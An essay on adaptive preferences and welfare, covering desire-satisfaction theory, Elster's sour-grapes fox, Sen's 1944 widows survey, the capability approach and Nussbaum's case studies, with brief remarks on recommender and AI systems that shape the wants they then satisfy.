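# Adaptive preferences and AI that shapes the desires it then satisfies

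## Preferences, welfare and where wants come from

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the options they have. Someone who cannot afford a car may come to think that driving is overrated. Philosophers and economists are interested in such preferences because much thinking about welfare, or how well a person's life goes for them, starts from the idea that people do better when they get what they want. If people's wants shift to fit what is available, they can get what they want without their situation improving.

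The problem is harder when someone else changes a person's wants. If a firm, a school or a piece of software changes what someone wants and then supplies it, has it helped that person? Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises the worry that AI could become very effective at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Parents and teachers also change what children want and then supply it, and few people think that this makes the benefit unreal. Creating a want before satisfying it therefore does not seem enough to show that a system has not helped.

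### Wants, tastes, expectations and habits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A desire, or want, is an attitude to a single thing. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, show why the difference matters for welfare. Simply counting satisfied desires gives a strong desire for a good job the same weight as a weak desire for a new bicycle. Ranking the options avoids this, because the person prefers the job without the bicycle to the bicycle without the job.

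Tastes, expectations and habits also differ from preferences and desires. Take a woman who orders tea every afternoon at the café next to her office. Her taste is for good coffee over tea, but she expects this café to burn its coffee, so she prefers its tea. Her desire at four o'clock is just for something hot. After a few months, she orders tea out of habit, before looking at the menu. If the café then buys a better coffee machine, her taste stays the same. Her preference would change if she heard about the machine, but habit might keep her ordering tea for weeks, and her receipts would not show why.

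A change in what people choose can have different sources, and some are harmless, such as a corrected belief about coffee. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing can be explained by changes in information, prices and income, without any change in underlying preferences. If that were right in general, there would be little to worry about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt it. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, adults lose interest in what they loved as children, and it is hard to make sense of refining a taste or restraining oneself if only beliefs change. Researchers have modelled several outside influences on preferences, including imitation, upbringing and the effect of what firms produce on what people consume.

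Everyone's wants have causes of this kind. An outside cause cannot discredit a want all by itself, or no want would survive.

### What a satisfied want is worth

The desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they desire. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that, on standard versions, a desire counts as satisfied when the desired thing happens, even if the person never hears of it and feels nothing. Stronger desires count for more. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in pleasurable experience. Objective-list theories hold that it consists in having certain goods, such as friendship, health or understanding, that benefit a person whether or not they want or enjoy them.

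Much of the desire theory's appeal comes from an idea that Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that giving someone things he will never find attractive could benefit him. But a provider can create this connection either by giving people what they already find attractive or by changing what they find attractive until they like what it offers.

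Most defenders of the theory do not count every desire. In one of Heathwood's examples, a person longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual solution, which goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is to ask what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts the resulting theories by how much they demand. Some count people's actual preferences, some count those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, and some count those people would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. The more demanding versions also require consistency, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, should prefer A to C.

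Fumagalli explicitly says that the conditions on informed preferences do not require any particular psychological process behind them, so they do not exclude a want because of where it came from. If a person knows exactly how a video app works, how many hours it takes and that its designers tuned it to hold attention, and he ranks the evening's options without contradicting himself, his desire to spend the evening on the app still meets the conditions.

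Idealising preferences raises its own problem. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarked that a gift of caviar would do him no favour unless it was part of some sensible training of his palate. He might want caviar if he were fully informed, but he would get nothing out of it with his current tastes. In a case like this, changing what a person wants makes the thing supplied a benefit to them.

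### Welfare itself, or evidence of it

The claim that welfare consists in satisfied preferences is easy to confuse with the claim that satisfied preferences are evidence of welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be.

Economists have treated desires both as evidence of welfare and as what determines it. Heathwood describes how A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took welfare to consist in states of consciousness and used desires, measured in money, as an indirect measure of those states. Later economists defined welfare by desires alone. In 1977, John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of a person's good is "his own wants and his own preferences". Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue for something closer to the older position. They argue that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, because people often prefer things for reasons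 other than their own interest, and false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But economists can still use preferences as indicators of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, spells this out as three conditions. The person must have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, must be competent to evaluate what is good for her, and must be aiming at her own good when she chooses. Someone who drinks a glass of water without knowing it contains arsenic fails the first condition. Someone in emotional collapse may misjudge what would be good for her. A mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger is not aiming at her own good.

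If preferences are evidence of what benefits people, a doubtful origin matters because it can make that evidence less reliable. Suppose that half of 200 office workers would benefit from a standing desk. At first, 60 of those who would benefit want one, as do 10 of the others. Wanting the desk is then good evidence, because 60 of the 70 people who want it, about 86 percent, would benefit. A manufacturer then runs a campaign that leads 90 people in each group to want the desk. Of these 180 people, 90 would benefit, which is 50 percent, the same share as among all the office workers. The desk is as useful as before, but wanting one no longer helps identify who would benefit.

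This damage is limited, and other evidence can repair it, such as whether people's backs hurt less after a year. Hausman goes further in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), where he argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. That seems right about welfare, but people may also have a claim to make their own choices, even bad ones.

It is hard to know when preferences have stopped being good evidence of welfare. A person with an induced preference, one that a provider helped to create and then satisfies, may have true beliefs and may be aiming at her own good. But her competence to judge that good is in doubt, and nobody can assess it without some idea of what is good for people. According to Hersch, Hausman relies on platitudes for this, for instance that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that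 platitudes lend just as much support to other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy, and that the measures disagree in hard cases. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds the evidential defence incomplete. Adaptation is likely to produce cases in which the measures disagree. People who have lowered their hopes may get what they choose, report that they are content and die young, which is one reason some economists prefer to look at capabilities, the real opportunities that people have.

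On the theory that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, a preference's doubtful origin cannot make it a misleading guide to the person's good, because there is no separate good for it to track. Satisfying even a planted want gives the person what the theory counts as welfare, so the want's origin can count against the theory only by providing a counterexample. Heathwood mentions one in which a man who cannot get what he really wants adapts his preferences to his predicament and then gets everything he wants. This looks like a misfortune, but the theory may have no way to count it as one.

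A defender can accept the verdict. Or she can borrow Heathwood's own treatment of the cherry pie, which does without any idealising. Eating the pie is good in itself for the person who wants it, and bad overall because the illness afterwards frustrates so many other desires. In the same way an induced want might be good to satisfy, taken alone, and bad to have because it crowds out the rest of a life. This works well for partial adaptation. It works badly for thorough adaptation, where the person has no competing desires left to frustrate. (Whether a new desire together with its satisfaction adds any welfare in the first place is a separate dispute.)

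The other way out is for the theory to count only preferences with a respectable history. The defender must then explain what makes a history respectable. Greaves and Lederman point out that a preference theory may not include conditions that rest on a prior view of what is good for people, because that view, rather than their preferences, would then determine what is good for them. A rule that excludes exactly the histories that lead people to want bad things rests on such a view. A rule that excludes every want that developed outside the person's control avoids this circularity, but it also excludes a fondness for the songs of one's childhood.

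### Reading preferences off choices

In practice, analysts usually infer people's rankings from their choices rather than asking for them, a method economists call revealed preference. On the simplest rule, a person who picks X when Y is available reveals that they consider X at least as good as Y. The method includes a consistency test, which that person fails if they pick Y and reject X on another occasion when both are available. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but inferring preferences from choices remains standard.

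Inferring people's preferences from their choices can go wrong in familiar ways. In an example adapted from Greaves and Lederman, a man leaves home at six because he wrongly thinks that leaving at half past six would make him miss his train. His choice doesn't mean that he likes standing on platforms. Choices can also depend on what else is available. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. And sick people would prefer to be well, though they can't show this preference through any choice.

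Adaptation adds two difficulties. First, choices show preferences only among the options on offer, so a woman who never cared about university and a woman who gave up hoping for it leave identical records if neither was offered a place. Second, choices can change over time. If a man chooses a novel over short videos in January and the reverse in March, an analyst can call him inconsistent or say that his preference has changed, but neither description settles which ranking should measure how well he is doing.

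These difficulties also apply to recommender systems, software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on these systems uses preference satisfaction as its justification but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. There is evidence that personalisation helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings produced substantial but uneven gains for consumers, compared with one bestseller list for everybody. But the experimenters measured those gains as consumer surplus, the difference between what a thing is worth to buyers and what they pay, and economists ordinarily estimate that worth from choices. If a ranking also changes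 what people want, the measured gains reflect those changed wants as well as better service.

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has a similar gap. Kanwal and Tran observe in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that most of this work treats human preferences as fixed targets, although people form their preferences partly by using AI systems.

### How wants and the world come to match

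A want and the world usually come to match because the world changes, as when an applicant gets the job. The want can also change to fit the world, and how it changes matters a good deal.

A person may stop wanting something because they can't have it. Jon Elster, the theorist who named adaptive preferences, found this pattern in the fable of the fox and the grapes. It can happen without anyone planning it or profiting from it. If the thing really is unattainable, it may even be sensible to stop wanting it.

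Oppression can shape what a person hopes for. People who have always been treated with contempt or neglect may learn to ask for little, and their modest wants then help to sustain an arrangement that benefits others. Satisfying those wants does not answer the complaint that somebody could have widened their options, even if they are glad of what they get.

A provider can also change a person's wants to fit what it supplies. Scarcity does not cause this change, and the supply is often endless. The provider gains each time the person acts on the want, so it has a reason to cultivate such wants whether or not they are good for anyone else. *Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as natural in itself but sees danger in large or rapid shifts that a system drives, especially when they leave the person worse off. That is a reasonable first statement of the worry, but the dispute is about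 what counts as "worse off".

In all of these situations, somebody has to judge whether satisfying the want benefits the person. An outsider who judges that it doesn't comes close to paternalism, which means overriding or discounting a person's own judgement for their own good. The situation is slightly different when a provider has already interfered by shaping the want, because deferring to the person's present wants may then mean deferring to the provider.

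The following cases test these possibilities one by one, though some, particularly disability and musical education, don't fit any of the patterns neatly. The fox that can't reach the grapes comes first because its case involves no oppressor or supplier.

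## The fox and the sour grapes

In the fable credited to Aesop, a hungry fox sees grapes on a vine, jumps for them and can't reach them. He walks away saying they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the story a standard example in philosophy by treating it as a case of adaptive preference formation. At first the fox prefers eating the grapes to leaving them. Once he believes he can't have them, his preference reverses, although the grapes haven't changed and he has learned nothing about how they taste.

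Elster attributes the change to a drive, a blind causal process that adjusts the fox's desires to his options without his deciding or noticing. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and the discomfort eases when the grapes seem worse. If someone asked the fox why he was leaving, he would say the grapes were sour and not mention that he had tried to reach them.

*Self-Management* (Bovens, 2021) retells an experiment from the late 1950s that makes such a process easier to believe in. The psychologists Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then had them tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They paid some people well for saying this and others poorly. Afterwards, the poorly paid people were more likely to say that they really had enjoyed the task. On the usual explanation, the money gave the well-paid people a reason for what they had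 said, while the others lacked one and changed their opinion of the task instead. The pressure came from something people had done rather than something they couldn't have, so the experiment supports Elster's account only indirectly.

### Changing the belief and changing the desire

Bovens points out that the fox responds differently in different versions of the fable. In Phaedrus's first-century Latin version, he tells the grapes that they aren't ripe yet. He likes sweet grapes as much as ever, but he has changed his belief about these. In a nineteenth-century English version, he declares that he has no taste for grapes, so his desire has changed. In La Fontaine's seventeenth-century French version, he says that such grapes are good for low-lives. Bovens calls this a change of frame, meaning that the fox now attends to different features of the grapes. A smoker changes frames when he finds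 the shop closed and reminds himself that cigarettes are bad for him. He isn't deceiving himself, because he already knew they were.

The fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration of an adaptive preference, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour is mistaken, but one who comes to want not to eat them makes no mistake and gets what he wants.

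This difference matters for the desire-satisfaction theory. Someone who counts only informed preferences can discount the mistaken fox's preference for leaving the grapes, because he would want them if he tasted one and learned that they were sweet. They can't discount the preference of a fox who knows that the grapes are sweet but no longer cares for sweet things on that ground, because he has no false belief about the grapes to correct.

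It is often hard to tell which kind of change has taken place in a real person. Bovens imagines a friend who flies between New York and Boston for work and dislikes the idea of taking the train. A year later, her company makes her take the train, and she says she finds it quite nice. She may now believe that flying takes six hours door to door, when she used to say four. She may have got used to the train and lost her taste for flying, or she may now be thinking about carbon emissions. Most likely, it is a bit of each.

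### The objection to utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge actions and policies by how much welfare they produce, and the utilitarians Elster has in mind measure welfare by satisfied wants. In the book's title chapter, Elster remarks that, for them, the fox loses no welfare when he is kept away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping him away. In an earlier version of the chapter, published in 1982, Elster raises this problem for all varieties of utilitarianism, whether they add up welfare or average it, and whether they measure the strength of preferences or only their order.

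Holton finds two objections here. One is that adaptable preferences may not settle what to do. Suppose the train traveller and all her colleagues adapt completely to any travel policy, so that they will prefer planes if the company puts them on planes and trains if it puts them on trains. Managers who want to satisfy the staff's preferences can then choose either policy and turn out to be right. If people could adapt to anything, managers could choose any policy and still satisfy them. On the standard definition of satisfaction, which *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* adopts, it makes no difference whether the company changed its policy to suit the staff or the staff changed their minds to suit the policy.

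Nobody adapts to everything, so in practice this is a matter of degree. The managers could go by what the staff preferred before the policy, or ask how strongly the staff hold their preferences afterwards. Both would help somewhat, but going by earlier preferences ignores anything the staff have learned since, and the strength of an adapted preference may depend on how long someone has had to adapt.

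Holton's other objection is that satisfying an adaptive preference doesn't seem good enough. However well the fox copes without the grapes, he would have done better if someone had given them to him. That seems right, but it isn't clear that this has anything to do with how his preference changed. The fox in the story is desperately hungry, and a fox who had knowingly and patiently trained himself out of wanting grapes would also have done better with something to eat. So the example may only support an objective-list theory of welfare. Dale Dorsey raises a similar suspicion about adaptive preferences in general in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018).

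### Character planning

People also change their desires on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. He thinks that sour grapes undermine a person's autonomy, roughly her control over her own life, and that character planning doesn't have to. Someone who moves to the country and works at liking long walks is planning her character in a small way. Like the fox, she is adjusting her wants to what is available, so explaining how she differs from him takes some care.

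*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) collects Elster's contrasts between the fox and the planner. The fox tends to overshoot, despising the grapes when he only needed to stop wanting them, while a planner can try to fit her wants exactly to what is possible for her. Sour grapes usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach, and planning usually involves thinking more of what is within reach. Colburn takes these as descriptions of typical cases rather than definitions. Elster also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, shape the planner's. For example, the woman in the country wants to be someone who enjoys walking, while the fox has no preference about what to prefer.

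Learning can look like sour grapes too, but a person who learns changes her preference because she has tried something. One rough way to tell the two apart is to restore the option she lost. Breakey suggests in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that many of Elster's examples involve people who scorn something they still want. If the grapes came within reach, such a fox would soon admit that he had always wanted them. But if the train traveller has found that she gets a lot of work done on the train, she has a reason to keep taking it even when the company starts paying for flights again.

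In the fable of the sour grapes, a constraint changes what the fox prefers. Precommitment is close to the reverse, because a person chooses a constraint to suit the preferences they already have. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast.

### The Stoic and the Buddhist

Stoics and Buddhists recommend living in a way that looks much like what the fox does. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, whom Breakey quotes, warned that anyone who desires things outside their own control is bound to be disappointed, and that whoever can grant or withhold what a person wants is that person's master. Breakey adds that hopeless desires bring fear and stress, can be unpleasant to have, and take time from everything else when people pursue them. Elster partly agrees, calling it a valid doctrine that freedom involves "the ability to accept and embrace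 the inevitable".

A Stoic can give up the grapes without believing anything false about them. He can still say that they are sweet and whoever gets them is lucky. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he hadn't stopped wanting the grapes through an illusion about them. A Buddhist tries to expose an illusion in the desire itself. Stoics and Buddhists also act on a standing wish to have only desires that fit the world, and Holton thinks this makes their adjustment look like perfectly rational planning.

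Few people follow a Stoic regimen, though. They tell themselves to grow up, or burn some old photographs, or listen to a friend who tells them to get over somebody. Breakey argues that this is often deliberate enough to count as shaping one's own ends. He defends even largely unconscious adjustment, as long as the person is aware on some level that the pursuit is failing, is unhappy about this and has no reason to expect improvement. In Breakey's view, the fox goes wrong when he moves from thinking that wanting these grapes does him no good to thinking that they wouldn't be good for anyone. Breakey also distinguishes adjustment from resignation, in which someone still wants a thing but comes to believe that her wants don't matter.

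People easily misjudge what is inevitable. Bovens describes someone who adapts to being grossly underpaid by developing simple tastes, when perhaps he should ask his boss for a raise. If he adapts well enough, he may never find out whether the boss would have agreed.

Planning one's desires also has limits. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster says that in his earlier work he was too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. Some states are hard to reach by aiming at them. Insomniacs who try to fall asleep make it harder to sleep, and someone who checks every morning whether she has stopped missing her ex-husband is still thinking about him. For cases like this, Bovens advises adopting a routine and following it without keeping the goal in mind. This can succeed, but it means that even a planned character forms partly without the planner's awareness.

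### What might be wrong with the fox's preference

Elster says the fox's preference is faulty because it is not autonomous. Colburn objects that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster treats it as whatever remains after setting aside desires shaped by suspect processes, so he can't use it to explain why those processes are suspect. His contrasts with character planning don't explain this either. The fault can't be that the fox's preference has a cause, because a planned preference has causes too. It can't be that the process is unconscious, or every ordinary desire for food and sleep would be suspect. The contrast between drives and meta-preferences also fails. A person who is always very hungry might openly cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. Her hunger is a drive that shapes her preferences, but this looks like character planning.

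Colburn proposes that the fault is covert influence. An influence on a person's preference is covert if it would no longer explain the preference once she knew about it. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, and people in the audience come out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning passes this test because the planner knows why she is changing.

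This works very well for the fox who changes his belief, but less well for the one who loses his taste for grapes. He could cheerfully say, "I went off grapes because I could never get any", and still not want one. Colburn could reply that the fox's preference is then harmless, but this kind of preference causes the most trouble for utilitarians.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. As Breakey reports, Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, and he thinks this matters more than how she got it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to get rich from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game, and she would feel a real loss if someone stopped her playing. It would be odd to discount her preference because of what her parents did.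 Breakey adds that most people want to be happy, so most will endorse having dropped a desire that only frustrated them.

It is hard to say how much reflection the test requires. If a person only has to think it over with her present values, thorough adaptation will help her pass, because those values have adapted too. If she has to know everything relevant about the lives she might have led, hardly anyone could take the test. Something in between seems reasonable, but people could still disagree about many particular cases.

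In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari (2021) looks for the fault in the person's reasoning. People compare options by criteria and then form an overall judgement about what to do. The fact that an option is unavailable can count in that judgement, but it isn't a reason to change the criteria. In one of Eftekhari's examples, a driver with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If she can't get the efficient car, it makes sense to buy the elegant one, but her commute is just as long, so she has no reason to decide that elegance matters more. She would make the same kind of mistake if she changed what a criterion meant, for instance if she still said she wanted an economical car but now meant one with cheap insurance.

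Eftekhari's account explains why Stoic adjustment can be rational. A Stoic can stop pursuing what he can't have without changing his standards. The account explains less about tastes that never rested on reasons. If the fox liked grapes for no reason and then stopped liking them, he had no standards to distort.

Part of the trouble may be that these philosophers are asking different questions. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, doubts that autonomy is a good criterion of rationality. She thinks the idea became popular because people confused whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it adds to a person's well-being.

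### An applicant who comes to prefer nursing

Suppose a woman applies to medical school because she wants to work out what is wrong with people and decide how to treat them. When she was fifteen, she watched a doctor find the cause of her brother's seizures after two others got it wrong. The school rejects her in March. By September she is on a nursing course and says she would rather be a nurse than a doctor, because doctors hardly see their patients.

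What she says about doctors is a belief, and it matters where she got it. If she worked on a ward over the summer and watched how the doctors spent their days, she has learned something. If she came to believe it the week after the rejection, with no new evidence, she is like the fox who calls the grapes sour. Or she may have known it all along and only now started to dwell on it, like the smoker outside the closed shop.

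For Elster, the next question is whether she changed her preference deliberately or it changed without her intending it. It would be character planning if she had decided in April to give nursing a fair try, talked to nurses and looked for things to like about it. If she instead found herself saying that doctors are arrogant and that she had never really wanted to be one, this would look more like sour grapes, particularly because it overshoots. If the medical school offered her a place in October and she dropped nursing the same day, that would suggest she had wanted medicine the whole time. Turning the place down would be weaker evidence that she had come to prefer nursing, since by then she would have friends on the nursing course and have paid the fees.

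Colburn's test is whether her preference could survive a full explanation of where it came from. A blunt friend might tell her that she looks down on medicine only because she was rejected. If she has no other reason for her view of doctors, she can't accept this explanation and stay as confident in that view. If she answers that of course the rejection started it, and that she then set out to make the best of nursing, there is no covert influence for the friend to reveal.

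Bruckner's test is easier for her to pass. She likes the course and wants to be happy, so she would probably endorse her preference if she thought about it. But suppose she doesn't know that the school lets people apply again and accepts a fair number of those who do. Then she has adapted to a limit that doesn't exist, and she might not endorse her preference once she found out.

Eftekhari's account is stricter about what can justify a change in values. The applicant put diagnosis first because of what happened to her brother, and a rejection letter doesn't change that. She can sensibly choose nursing because medicine is closed to her, but the letter is no reason to think that time at the bedside matters more than diagnosis, or to start counting it as diagnosis when she notices that a patient is upset. A year on the wards might give her a real reason to change her priorities.

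Even if she fails all of these tests, nursing may be good for her. She might have talked herself into it during a bad week in March and still, ten years later, love her work and hate to lose it, as Amy would hate to lose tennis. She can judge that better than her friend can, although the friend may remember March more accurately. It is much harder to say whether she would have been better off as a doctor. Her happiness as a nurse is weak evidence about that, because she has tried only nursing. Her happiness also can't show that the school was right to reject her, since she might never have come to prefer nursing if it had let her in.

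## Deprived people who say they are content

In 1944, a year after a great famine in the area, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health near Calcutta. Many respondents were widows or widowers. Of the widowers, 45.6 percent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet Indian widows as a group tended to have particularly poor diets and health.

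The economist Amartya Sen made these answers well known. The percentages above are from his essays, as cited by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in *Women and Human Development*. Lal and Seal probably published the original results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen takes the widows as evidence that people who quietly accept deprivation complain less than their situation warrants, so a utilitarian who judges by their dissatisfaction will underestimate how badly off they are.

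### What the widows' answers can show

The percentages compare what two groups of people said and include no medical findings, so the claim that the widows misjudged their health rests on what researchers know about Indian widows in general.

The two groups may also have differed in ways that affect health. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, cites later figures in which about 55 percent of Indian women aged sixty and over were widows, but only about 15 percent of the men were widowers. This is partly because husbands were about six years older than their wives, and partly because widowers remarry more often, as MacroScan notes. The men who were still widowers in 1944 may therefore have been unusually old or sick, while the widows may have been younger and more typical.

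A survey of people receiving food relief in the famine of 1943 suggested that more men than women were dying. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, points out that women seem to have been overrepresented among the people questioned, and that a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because her husband is one of them. She is therefore more likely to report the death of a male relative than of a female one, even if men and women die at the same rate.

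Differences of this kind seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in the 1944 survey, which is about 43 percentage points. No widow answered "indifferent", which Sen considers a more subjective category than "ill". Even a fairly healthy group should include some people who feel so-so.

But the gap doesn't show which group was misjudging its health. The widowers may have complained too much. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to having someone look after them and may be unusually discontented once that person is gone, and many of the widowers had lost the person who cooked for and nursed them. The widows may also have known they were ill and not said so. Nussbaum notes that women in oppressive surroundings often tell people they trust something very different from what they say in public, and a widow who depended on her in-laws for food had reason to be careful about what she told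 a stranger.

The survey also asked about health, not about what people wanted. It is decent evidence that complaints are a poor guide to who is worst off, but much weaker evidence that the widows had reduced their desires, which is the claim that matters for desire-satisfaction theories.

### Sen's argument

Sen's argument doesn't depend on the survey, though. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. It is hard to believe that he is doing well just because he is satisfied. Sen accepts that happiness is part of what makes a life go well, and objects only to treating it as all that matters.

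People can reach this state for fairly sensible reasons. Those who have long been deprived may be used to it, not know that things could be different, or have given up hope. A woman who sees her situation this way has good reason to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this protects her from constant disappointment. If the adjustment works, she will score quite well on a measure of happiness or fulfilled desires, even though she is just as underfed as before.

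Suppose one of two sisters wants ten things and has seven of them, while the other has learned to want only two and has both. The first has 70 percent of what she wants and the second has 100 percent, so an official who helps the less satisfied sister will help the one who has more.

A defender of the desire theory might answer that the second sister doesn't care about the other things. Sen doubts that her lack of desire for them shows this. Someone can sensibly say that she still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it. Desires help keep people's aims realistic, so a person may stop desiring what she can't get but still think it valuable. Sen also finds it more natural to say "I desire it because I value it" than the reverse. That seems right about health and schooling, but less so about things like ice cream, where valuing something may be little more than desiring it.

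The fox in the fable had wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Nussbaum points out that Sen's account also includes people who have lived without something all their lives, or have always been told it is not for people like them. These people may have no earlier desire to go back to. The company in the train example could ask what its staff had preferred before the travel policy changed, but a woman who grew up without a school nearby may never have wanted to go to one.

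### Capabilities instead of satisfaction

Sen proposes looking at what people can do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in community life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Two women who spend every evening at home have the same functioning, but they have different capabilities if one stays in because she likes it and the other because the streets aren't safe.

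This approach is meant to avoid the problem of adaptation because whether a woman can read or get enough to eat doesn't depend on how she feels about it. Some writers have reported that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for her whether or not she thinks in those terms. They also leave evidence even when no one complains. In the figures Sen used in 1987, there were 102 women for every 100 men in Africa but only 93 in India. With Africa's ratio and the same number of men, India would have had about 30 million more women.

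Comparing capabilities is harder than comparing scores on a satisfaction survey. Sen's minimal rule is that one life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. This settles some comparisons, but comparing a healthy woman who can't read with a sick woman who can requires somebody to judge how much health matters relative to literacy.

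Adaptation can also affect assessments based on capabilities. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that if a group decides democratically which capabilities to count, members who grew up expecting little may leave out things they think are beyond them. A person may also have an opportunity without realising it, or may believe that she shouldn't take it. A researcher who respects her choices will then record that she freely chose not to use it. Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, warns that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach, though people often cite it as a main reason for adopting that approach.

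Nussbaum deals with this by arguing for a definite list of central capabilities that every government should guarantee to its citizens. Sen has never been willing to endorse such a list. Nussbaum's includes health, bodily integrity and practical reason, which involves thinking critically about one's own life. She keeps a capability on the list even where many women say they don't want it. She wants governments to provide the opportunity and let each woman decide whether to use it.

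Nussbaum also uses the list to decide which adaptations to worry about. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave this up. Most short people who dream of playing professional basketball give that up too, and are probably better off for it. Under feudalism, peasants didn't aspire to political equality. All of these people adjusted to what they could get, but only the peasants went without something that people have a right to. In Nussbaum's view, Elster's theory lacks this distinction because it has no account of which goods are central.

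This sorts the cases better than asking how the preference came about, but the result depends mostly on which goods are on the list. Somebody who doubts that political equality is a central good won't change their mind on learning that the peasants had adapted to living without it.

### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum uses the lives of two Indian women to show what adaptation looks like. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with as wives. Until her husband had a vasectomy, she thought she might still have children with him. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

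Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and couldn't be promoted. She didn't protest. At home, she did all the housework and supported the children from her wages while her husband spent his on himself. According to Nussbaum, none of this struck her as wrong, and she didn't waste time wishing for anything else.

Nussbaum thinks that Jayamma had adapted more deeply than Vasanti. Vasanti knew that her situation was bad but lacked the idea that she had rights which her husband was violating. Jayamma would have needed to see first that her situation was bad, and then that she had a right to a better one.

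The same two steps appear among severely malnourished women whom Nussbaum met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable clean water supply. Before the government ran a consciousness-raising programme there, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change, they said they were cleaner now.

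The programme increased these women's wants faster than anyone satisfied them, and they became much more discontented. If welfare were the share of their present desires that was fulfilled, the programme might well have made them worse off, at least until the water arrived. Nussbaum thinks it matters that they were pleased with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back. Their approval is some evidence that the programme helped, although the programme had also taught them what to want.

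### Baber's reply

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) defends preference theories against arguments of this kind. Baber argues that most of the women in Nussbaum's examples are making the best of bad options, and would choose something better if it were available and they knew about it. Baber concludes that they are badly off because they aren't living the lives they would prefer, and that a preference theory can account for this without a list of central capabilities.

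Some people acquire a taste for their circumstances. Baber argues that even they are typically better off having that taste satisfied, and that their lives go badly because they can't get things they would themselves rank higher. Someone who has come to like cheap, coarse rice is better off with a bowl of it than without one, though she may do better still with a wider choice of food.

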